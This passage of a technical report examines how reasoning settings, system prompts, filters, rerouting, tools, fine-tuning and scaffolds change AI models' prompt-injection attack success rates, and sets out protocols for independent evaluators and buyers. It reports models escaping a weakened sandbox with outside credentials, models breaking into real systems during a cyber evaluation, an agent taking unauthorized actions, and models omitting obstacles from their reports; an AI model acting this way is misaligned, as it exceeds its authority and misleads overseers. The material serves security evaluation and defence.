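Turning on thinking more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) of Opus 4.8 as a coding agent and nearly doubled it as a browser agent. The two tests used different attacks and different tools, so either difference could have reversed the effect. The Opus 5 results are harder to interpret because Anthropic's filters sent some of its requests to Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 answered its own requests, and its ASR against an earlier, weaker version of the same attacker was slightly higher with thinking on (0.3% versus 0.15%). That difference is about 12 attempts in 8,000 and could be chance.

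Conley and Chang want providers to publish how such settings, including reasoning modes, temperature and levels of filtering, affect safety. These figures would be most useful to a buyer if they came from the same kind of product the buyer uses, since a coding result would have misled anyone running Opus 4.8 in a browser about the direction of the effect.

### Standing instructions

A developer writes the system prompt for its consumer app, but a company that uses the API writes its own prompt and can leave it empty. Anthropic tests its models both ways and reports that the safety instructions in its app's prompt improved how the models handled harmful requests in single-turn and multi-turn tests.

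The improvement does not appear on every topic. In conversations about manipulating elections, the share of appropriate responses rose from 88% to 93% for Fable 5, fell from 91% to 87% for Sonnet 5 and stayed at 91% for Opus 5. The margins of error are 4 to 6 points, so all three results are compatible with no effect.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) gives an example about honest reporting rather than resistance to attack. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. A company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own coding agent does not get those instructions and may need to write and test similar ones.

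More insistent instructions can make a model less accurate. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models to review their own answers for bias, using increasingly forceful wording but the same number of model calls. The 300 questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer is sometimes "cannot be determined" from the passage. The most forceful wording lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. Models tended to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer.

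Attackers may also try to steal the system prompt itself. In Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks in the "prompt extraction" category, which try to make a model reveal its instructions, succeeded 41.33% of the time across all 15 models. That figure is based on only 75 attacks, but it is still a reason to keep passwords and customer data out of the prompt, so that a successful extraction does little harm.

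### Filters, with and without

Few vendors publish the figures a buyer would need to judge the effect of filters. When VentureBeat compared four companies' documents in spring 2026, Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI reported only one score, for connections to outside services, and Google reported none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since added injection results to its GPT-5.6 card, as TechRepublic reported in August.

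Anthropic's results include some of the clearest evidence that a deployment can be much safer than the bare model. In the July card, professional testers' attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with "auto mode" on. With ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, successes fell from about 406 to one.

Auto mode has two layers. Detectors inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A second classifier inspects what the agent is about to do and blocks dangerous actions. If the bare model's ASR is b, and the layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the successful attacks independently of each other, the remaining ASR is

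b × m₁ × m₂

For Opus 4.8, the two layers together let through about 0.25% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Two independent layers that each missed 5% would give the same result. Anthropic does not report results for each layer separately in this test, so one of them may have provided most of the protection.

The September card also includes a harder test, in which Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of all 8,000 attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

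| Model | Attempts, detectors off | Attempts, detectors on | Scenarios, detectors off | Scenarios, detectors on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking off | 40.30% | 37.51% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

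The detectors stopped about 80% of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only 19% of those on Sonnet 5, or 7% with thinking off, so a buyer cannot assume that a filter will work as well on one model as on another. Adding the detectors also changes which model has the lowest ASR, from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1, so a company that chose by the score without detectors would have picked the weaker combination. Perhaps the attacks that still work on Sonnet 5 are also the ones that look least suspicious, but Anthropic offers no explanation.

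The detectors cut Fable 5.1's ASR by more than three quarters, but the last two columns show that the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. Filters of this strength help most where an attacker gets few tries, or where the defender notices repeated failures and blocks the source. Anthropic considers the test far more favourable to attackers than real use, because the attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios.

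Older results follow the same pattern. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios, so the improvement may amount to three scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards.

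### Filters that raise the score

Filters can also make a deployment weaker than the bare model, as the rerouting did for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The July card lists an ASR of 0.56% for Opus 5 as a coding agent under Gray Swan's earlier attacker, with thinking on and no injection detectors. The September card lists 2.68% for the same model and the same kind of test. Between the two tests, Anthropic began running its tests with its cybersecurity classifier on, and in the September test 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Sonnet 5, which had no such rerouting, scored about 0.3% both times, so a change in the attacker is unlikely to explain the fivefold rise.

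In Fable 5.1's browser results, the filters moved about 16% of attempts to an older model, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. But rerouting made no visible difference on Gray Swan's public benchmark, where 1 of 1,653 attacks succeeded when a substitute answered and 4 of 5,471 succeeded when Fable 5.1 did. People devised that benchmark's attacks against other models, whereas Gray Swan's automated attacker trained on earlier Claude models. This may be why a reply from an older Claude mattered so much more in the coding test.

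The effect extends to misuse. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was slightly less aligned overall with its substitutes than alone, because the substitutes, which are older models, answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. The older models may also be less able to help with those requests, so a higher failure rate does not necessarily mean greater danger.

A bare-model score can be too high or too low for a deployed system. It was about 400 times too high for Opus 4.8 in a browser with auto mode, and about five times too low for Opus 5 in a coding agent with rerouting and no detectors.

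### What the model can reach

Tools affect both an attacker's chances and the harm a successful attack can do. Anthropic points out that every page a browser agent visits could carry an attack, and that a hijacked agent can click, fill in forms and download files. A chatbot with no tools reads only what the user types and can do harm only through what it writes.

The same model can be easier or harder to attack depending on how it acts. On Gray Swan's public benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. The average over all three was 1.0%, so a company building a screen-operating agent would underestimate its risk about fourfold if it relied on the average.

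An ASR counts every success equally, regardless of how much harm it causes. Suppose an email assistant follows a planted instruction once in 1,000 malicious messages, about Fable 5.1's average rate for a single attempt on that benchmark. An attacker who sends the message to 1,000 inboxes would hijack one assistant on average. The attacker could obtain months of the victim's correspondence if the assistant can read and send mail freely, but would produce only a strange draft if the assistant can only draft replies for a person to approve. The ASR would be 0.1% in both cases if the test counted every time the assistant followed the planted instruction as a success.

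If the test counted only mail that left the account, removing the ability to send mail would lower the ASR to zero without changing the model. Narrow permissions are another reason a deployment can be safer than its model's score suggests. If the surrounding software enforces them, they protect the deployment whether or not the model recognizes the attack.

That condition does not always hold. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain an agent. The models could not complete most of the tasks without leaving it. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The test involved no attacker, and real sandboxes should be stronger, but a buyer who relies on a restriction should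 still check that the agent cannot work around it.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses an assistant that had withstood 6,000 hijacking attempts. By the Wilson formula, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.06% for attacks of the same kind, and it is weak evidence of how the assistant would withstand a more sophisticated attacker. Willison accepts that developers have made injection much harder, but still advises against any deployment in which one successful attack could cause irreversible damage. This is sound advice for a buyer whose model has a very low ASR, because no realistic number of test attempts can bring the upper limit to zero.

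### Further training by the customer

Some buyers fine-tune a model, which means they continue its training on their own examples, such as past customer conversations. The published score was measured before this training changed the model's weights. An attacker who can slip examples into the training data also gains a way to attack the model that no test of the original covers.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals because they are a product of training, and a skilled model without them can be much less safe on some tasks. For its tests of influence campaigns, Anthropic made a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, with less of the training that teaches the model to refuse, and told it to run a campaign to discourage people from voting. The variant scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 for carrying out the campaign, while the fully trained model refused to take part.

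A customer's fine-tuning is usually much milder than that, and its examples are rarely chosen to remove refusals. Anthropic's test therefore does not measure what happens when a bank fine-tunes a model on its help-desk records. Compression may be the closest comparison that has been scored. It also alters the weights without being meant to change refusals, and it left some models almost unaffected and others far weaker. A customer has no ASR for its fine-tuned model until it repeats the attacks on that model.

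### The program that runs the model

The scaffold determines what input the model receives at each step of a task, so it can change the outcome even when the weights, settings and user's request stay the same.

Gringras, a physician at Harvard, measured this with one model from each of six developers: Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6), OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), Meta (Llama 4 Maverick), DeepSeek (V3.2) and Mistral (Large 2). Each model answered questions from four benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds:

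- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator.
- A critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the first answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce, in which the model divides the question into parts, workers answer one part each without seeing the rest, and a final call combines their answers.

The benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods), a test of sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and a test of refusals. The refusal test has 125 requests that the model should decline and 375 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Gringras ran all 2,617 questions on six models under four conditions, which made 62,808 trials, and could score 60,112 of them.

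| Condition | Safe answers | Change from direct calls (95% interval) | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 pp (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 pp (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 pp (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

The last column borrows a measure from medicine, where it is the number of patients a doctor would have to treat for one extra patient to be harmed. Here it is the number of questions that produce one extra failure:

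1 / |change in the share of safe answers| = 1 / 0.073 ≈ 14

The "harm" is a wrong or biased benchmark answer, not an injury or a successful attack. The number also depends on the mix of questions. For map-reduce, it is 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ, but map-reduce improved the score on the refusal test.

The averages hide large differences between models. Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's total by 15.5 pp and DeepSeek's by 15.1 pp, but raised Llama 4's by 0.9 pp. On the sycophancy questions, Opus lost 16.8 pp and Llama gained 18.8 pp. The critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, although the table shows almost no harm from it. A company's product could therefore become much worse for its intended use while the average stayed the same.

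### How much of the effect is answer format

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce tended to drop the answer options before the questions reached the workers. In 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras recorded, 75 of the original questions contained markers for answer options, but at most five of the inputs to any one worker position contained them. Without the options, the workers answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not been given.

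To test how much this mattered, Gringras gave the options back to every worker and reran 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ on five models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
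| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

A fault in how the scaffold passed on the question caused most of the apparent loss of safety for Opus, but none of it for Llama 4. The new worker prompts also told the models to consider the options, so the options themselves may not account for all of the recovery. Longer reasoning is unlikely to have caused the original loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 percentage points.

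Question format can change scores even without a scaffold that breaks up questions. In a separate experiment on 220 matched items, Gringras asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% with choices and 53.3% without, and the BBQ score rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. A language model graded the open answers while a fixed rule graded the multiple-choice answers, so part of these gaps may come from grading. Either way, a multiple-choice score is a poor estimate of how a product behaves when its users type freely.

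The study has limits that matter for security. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software and also included it among the models tested, though the loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 percentage points when Opus is excluded. The scaffolds were simple standard designs, while products add search, memory and many more tools. Most importantly, nobody was attacking the models, so the figure of 14 cannot be converted into a number of extra successful attacks.

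A scaffold that divides requests could plausibly help an attacker, because a worker that receives one harmless-looking part of a harmful request is unlikely to refuse it. The improvement on the refusal test does not rule this out, because three quarters of the test's requests were harmless and a model could gain points by refusing less.

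## How independent evaluators can make results transferable

A buyer who changes a model's filters, settings and scaffold together cannot predict the combined effect by adding up the published effects of each change. Those effects were measured on different models with different attacks, and one change can alter the effect of another. An independent evaluator can measure the combined effect by running the same attacks on the configuration behind the published score and on the buyer's configuration. Other buyers can use the result if they can tell how closely their systems match either configuration.

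### A protocol

1. Define the claim and the deployment it covers. An evaluator cannot test "the model is secure", but can test whether a cheaper copy of a model lets through at most 3 percentage points (pp) more of a given set of attacks.
2. Fix every layer of both configurations and record it.
3. Send the same attacks to both configurations, in the same week and with the same grader, along with some ordinary tasks.
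4. Repeat the runs, on the old configuration as well as the new one.
5. Check a sample of the grades by hand.
6. Report the results for each type of attack, with an interval around each figure.
7. State in advance which changes would void the result.

The ordinary tasks in step 3 are a control, like the knowledge and reasoning questions that Kadadekar paired with refusal tests. If a new configuration changes both kinds of answer equally often, the model has become less stable in general, but if it changes mostly refusals, the problem is specific to the safeguards.

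In one of Kadadekar's experiments, the grading model received only the prompt and the answer, not the conditions that produced the answer. People who check grades by hand should also work without knowing those conditions, because someone who expects a compressed copy of a model to do worse may judge its borderline answers more harshly.

Results for a single attack type are imprecise. If 10 of 100 attacks of one type succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. Comparing ten types at once also makes a false alarm more likely, as with the nine product families. An apparent regression in one type is therefore a reason to retest that type with new attacks.

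The conditions in step 7 might include a new filter version, an attack method missing from the test, or a defect in the evaluator's own software. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, an auditor who cannot detect such changes must either repeat the whole audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system.

### The run record

A run record shows later readers exactly what the evaluator tested. The entries below describe an invented case in which a company has tested an open-weight model at 16 bits and now wants to serve a 4-bit copy.

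| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 3 pp more attacks succeed than in run 41 (the 16-bit original) |
| Deployment covered | English customer-service assistant on the company's own servers |
| Weights | Example-8B-Instruct, release 2; 4-bit AWQ copy, group size 128; file hash stored |
| Inference engine | vLLM 0.19.1; 16-bit calculations; prefix caching on; batch-invariant kernels off |
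| Hardware and batch | One NVIDIA H100; up to 32 requests per batch |
| Settings | Temperature 0; no repetition penalty; reasoning off; 2,048-token limit |
| Prompt | System prompt version 12; developer's chat template; copies of both stored |
| Filters | Input classifier version 3.1 on; no output filter |
| Tools and scaffold | Read-only order lookup; company's agent program, version 2.4 |
| Network access, as checked | Trial connection to an outside address failed just before the run |
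| Attacks | List version 5: 1,000 planted instructions in ten types, one try per run, three runs |
| Grader | Grading model, version and instructions stored; 200 grades checked by hand |
| Dates | 3–4 November 2026 |
| Result | 125 of 1,000 attacks succeeded in the first run |
| Evidence | Full inputs, outputs and grades in archive 42 |
| Void if | Any layer above changes, or the hand check finds more than 5% wrong grades |

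Published advice supports most of these fields. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping full logs with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the evaluator's code. A commentary in SC Media adds the version of the test environment, its effective network access, the state of the safeguards and an identifier for the stored evidence.

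The entries should come from the running system where possible, since defaults can differ from what the evaluator intended, as in Gray Swan's mislabelled Claude runs. For a hosted model, the evaluator will have to write "unknown" for the engine and hardware, but can still save the time of each request and the model name returned with each response.

### Paired comparison

Suppose that the invented company gets these results when it sends the same 1,000 attacks to the original and the 4-bit copy:

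| | Fails on the copy | Succeeds on the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the original | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Succeeds on the original | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 10.0% to 12.5%. Someone who saw only these two averages would have to treat them as separate samples, so the difference of 2.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points and could be due to chance.

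The table contains better evidence. The outcome stayed the same for 965 attacks, so the whole difference comes from the other 35, of which 30 changed in the attacker's favour and 5 against. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 45,000 tests. As with repeated runs of one test, only the attacks that change outcome count. If b of n attacks succeed only on the original and c only on the copy, the difference and its 95% margin are approximately

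(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

which here gives 2.5 pp ± 1.1 pp. Pairing also saves money. To get a margin of 1 pp with these rates, the company would need about 1,300 attacks if it ran each one on both configurations, but about 7,700 per configuration if it used separate sets. The saving shrinks when outcomes are so random that an attack's result on one configuration says little about its result on the other.

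The interval runs from 1.4 to 3.6 pp, so the company can conclude that the copy is weaker but not that the loss stays within its limit of 3 pp. It needs to test more attacks to determine that. A result of "no significant difference" would not have shown that the loss was within the limit either, since a small test can miss a large change.

Pairing the results for each request also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. When researchers compressed the cache of Mixtral 8x7B to 4 bits, most of the changes cancelled out this way. A company that had blocked every request known to work on the original model would have missed about 19 that worked only after compression.

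The evaluator should start by hand-checking the grades of the 35 changed attacks. In Kadadekar's first experiment, only 17 of 63 apparent changes were real. If the same share held here, about nine of the 35 changes would be real, and even an eight-to-one split among them would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The evaluator should also check a random sample of the unchanged attacks, because the grader may have made the same mistake twice.

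A paired test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the two configurations. If the company had also moved to a new engine, it could not have attributed the extra 2.5 pp to compression without running the original weights on the new engine too. Kadadekar's study of compressed copies had this weakness.

### What the interval covers

An evaluator can measure how often a fixed list of attacks succeeds, or estimate how often similar attacks succeed. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for tests of skill in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. They use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all similar questions that the set might have included.

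The two need different intervals. Suppose attack i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each try, and the evaluator tries each of n attacks K times. The variance of the measured ASR is then:

for this list: average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nK)

for similar attacks: the same amount + variance of the pᵢ / n

More tries reduce only the part of the uncertainty that has K in it. Cisco's test of GPT-5.4, with 55 successes from 2,006 prompts, can illustrate this. If those successes came from 110 prompts that each work half the time, the margins of error would be:

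| Tries per prompt | Margin for these 2,006 prompts | Margin for similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 pp | ±0.7 pp |
| 25 | ±0.1 pp | ±0.5 pp |

Twenty-five tries would make the score for the list almost exact but would add little information about prompts outside it. Buyers usually care about those prompts, so an evaluator with a fixed budget often does better to add attacks than tries. Even the wider interval covers only prompts that the same process might have produced, not new methods of attack.

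Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model together. This method requires more assumptions, but it often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy on 22 language models and three skill benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives an example of differences that an average can hide. Language models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, their results on the table questions varied less between tries at the same question but more from one question to another.

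### Checking that the tested system is the one in service

A buyer who runs an open-weight model can check its files by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the files changes. Users of a hosted model cannot see the files, and the fingerprint codes in OpenAI's responses varied too much to identify one configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis compare two other methods, behavioural fingerprinting and hardware attestation.

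In behavioural fingerprinting, the evaluator sends a set of prompts to the system during the test and stores the pattern of answers. A buyer later sends the same prompts to the live service and compares its answers with the stored ones. Fang and colleagues' audit of resellers worked this way. The provider does not have to cooperate, but the buyer learns only how probable it is that the system has changed.

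The number of probes needed to detect an update depends on how much the unchanged system's answers vary between runs. Suppose a provider's update changes 2% of answers. If the old system always gave the same answers, 80 probes would have an 80% chance of detecting the update. If 5% of answers already differed between runs and the update raised this to 7%, the buyer would need about 800 probes for the same chance, and 5% of checks on an unchanged system would raise a false alarm.

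Many existing methods address the easier problem of telling different models apart. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, which distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight queries. Such methods often average out the variation within a model, so they may miss a small change to a model whose name stays the same.

A dishonest provider could also recognize the probes and have a changed system return the old answers to them. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some probes, so that anyone can repeat the check, while keeping others secret and replacing them over time. If only the answers to the secret probes shift, the provider may have adapted to the public set. The probes should come from varied accounts and locations and resemble ordinary traffic. For a security check, some should be attacks from the original test.

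Hardware attestation requires the provider to build the check into its own servers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that shields its contents from the rest of the machine. At start-up, the provider commits to particular weights and a serving configuration. The hardware then issues a report that ties both to a cryptographic key, which the system uses to sign its answers. The evaluator keeps the report from the test. A buyer can later check whether a live answer's signature is tied to the same weights and configuration, without seeing the weights.

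Any change to the committed configuration produces a different report, even if the change is harmless, so a mismatch is a reason to retest but does not prove that security has fallen. A match covers only what the provider included in the commitment, so a filter that runs on another server could change without affecting the report.

Attestation also relies on the provider to set the system up honestly, and it offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation process. The main obstacle is cost. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May 2026 that commercial use would need suitable hardware, much engineering work and a key-management system, which did not yet exist for AI. Researchers are also developing zero-knowledge proofs that could let a provider prove mathematically that it had used a particular model without revealing the model.

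Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulators, because a provider may have reasons to hide a change from them. They recommend fingerprinting for researchers who want to know whether a system has drifted since an earlier experiment. Outsiders can start using fingerprinting without the provider's help, which they can't do with attestation.

### What official guidance covers

NIST has also drafted general advice on running benchmarks, numbered AI 800-2. It announced the first public draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network's guide from July still cites the draft.

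Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy does not show whether a system behaves consistently. An agent that always fails on the same 30% of tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails on a different 30% each time, but only the first has faults that its developer can find and fix one by one. The comment recommends running each task several times (the Princeton researchers use five runs), testing reworded versions of each request, and reporting how much the results vary on each task.

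Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they are asking NIST to adopt a framework they designed. The runs did not measure resistance to attackers, but whether a model fails consistently or randomly still matters for security, because an attacker can exploit a consistent weakness reliably and a random one by trying repeatedly.

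The International Network's guide mainly concerns tests of skill and explicitly excludes safeguard testing, even when that consists only of automated checks on refusals. But much of its advice also suits security tests. The Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgements and recording whether safeguards were on. It also warns that quantization, engine bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model without evaluators noticing. Evaluators should compare a small early sample with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

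The Network also advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on one part of the data and report results from another. It suggests 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result as a starting point. If a security tester refines attacks on the same scenarios used to measure the reported ASR, the figure will be higher than an attacker would achieve on new scenarios. That figure is useful as a worst case if the tester labels it as one.

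NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, in August 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organizations a four-stage method for building tests around their own objectives instead of relying on standard tests.

### Faults in the test environment

Evaluators can also be wrong about their own setup. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers before release, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, although the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. OpenAI (2026) found the same contradiction in Irregular's tests of OpenAI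 models, and Semafor reports that Meta's models were affected too.

In one scenario, Irregular had also given the fictional target a name that matched a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks for such overlaps but missed this little-known site. Because of these errors, some models left the simulation and broke into real systems.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but later concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real.

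Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts of how far the fault extended are hard to reconcile. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. A record of the environment used in each run would help settle the question.

Such a record would also have made the affected runs easier to find. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs that it thought could have had internet access and found three incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further case of similar severity.

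The record has to contain what a check found, because a record copied from the plan would have listed "no internet access" for every affected run. Trying a connection from inside the environment before the run could have exposed the open route with very little effort. Reading a sample of logs afterwards is a poor substitute. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 500 complete logs chosen at random would have less than a 5% chance of seeing an incident.

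Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside evaluators to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside that environment. Evaluators should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact, which may be wrong. Irregular plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last one.

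Clear instructions matter even when the environment works as planned. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and told them which networks they could attack. According to OpenAI, however, the institute did not explain how the models could use the open internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions there that it had not been authorized to take.

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include testing the controls on an agent before relying on them. After an incident, operators should confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents.

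Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, because real attackers use the internet, as Irregular points out. A model may score lower on hacking skill without internet access, so evaluators need to publish the network conditions along with the score.

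## What buyers can require, test and monitor

Suppose an online furniture retailer wants an AI assistant to answer customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds of up to €50. The retailer plans to use a model through the developer's API and supply its own system prompt and refund tool. Some customers will try to talk the assistant into refunds they are not owed, and fraudsters may hide instructions in email attachments. One vendor advertises an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.2%.

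### Questions for the shortlist

The retailer needs to know what the 1.2% measured and how much of it matches its own plans. In this invented case, the vendor gives these answers:

| Question | Vendor's answer | Retailer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | A dated snapshot | The same snapshot |
| When was the test? | August 2026 | Launch in January 2027 |
| Which hardware and inference engine? | Not disclosed | Whatever the API uses |
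| Which settings? | Reasoning on | Reasoning off, for faster replies |
| Which prompt and filters? | Vendor's prompt, standard filters | Retailer's prompt, standard filters |
| Which attacks? | 2,000 requests for help with crimes | Refund fraud and planted instructions |
| How many attempts? | One message per attack | Customers can keep writing |
| Who graded the answers? | A language model, error rate unknown | Any refund that is not owed counts |

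The undisclosed hardware probably matters least to the retailer, because changing the chip has rarely changed a refusal in tests. The reasoning setting matters more, since it moved one Grok model's multi-turn ASR by almost 45 percentage points (pp). The choice of attacks matters most. A list without refund fraud cannot show how often refund fraud will work, so the retailer can use the 1.2% only as a sign that the model refuses crude criminal requests. The same list could still help the retailer rule out a model that failed 40% of it.

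Conley and Chang suggest that procurement rules could require vendors to disclose both single-turn and multi-turn results. If a vendor does not, the buyer should commission an independent multi-turn test before approving the model. They also want separate figures for five attack strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over their 15 models, each strategy succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time. Within each strategy, however, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. The retailer therefore learns much more from the role-play score of the model it wants to buy than from hearing that role-play is a common attack.

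The testing company NSS Labs (2026) provides another set of questions in its guide for buyers, which focuses on filters and other controls outside the model. It developed the guide with AWS, F5 and Microsoft, which sell such controls.

### An acceptance test

The retailer has to run its own test because the published attacks don't match its risks. It builds the assistant as it will run in service, with the final prompt, filters and settings, and connects the refund tool to dummy accounts. Each trial is a whole conversation in which the attacker can send up to 20 messages, because limiting attack success to 1% per message would not limit it to 1% per customer.

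The retailer will accept an ASR below 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when p is 1%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The retailer therefore needs 299 trials without a successful attack. This test often rejects good systems. An assistant with a true ASR of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail it 78% of the time. The retailer can allow one or two successes if it runs more trials:

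| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true ASR is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true ASR is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The buyer has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 when one attack succeeds, an assistant with an ASR of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the buyer rewrites the prompt to block the successful attack, it has a new configuration and must restart the count, preferably with new attacks.

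The result is also weaker if some successful attacks go undetected. The refund tool's log reliably shows whether money moved, but a person or an automated grader has to judge the assistant's other answers. FAR.AI's automated grader missed 23.6% of successful attacks. At that miss rate, 299 clean results would only show that the ASR is below about 1.3%, and the retailer would need 391 to show that it is below about 1%.

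Comparing two versions takes more trials. Suppose the retailer also runs a simple chatbot without tools, which has an ASR of 3%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the next version's ASR is 6%. With separate attacks for each version and the usual 5% significance level, the number needed per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

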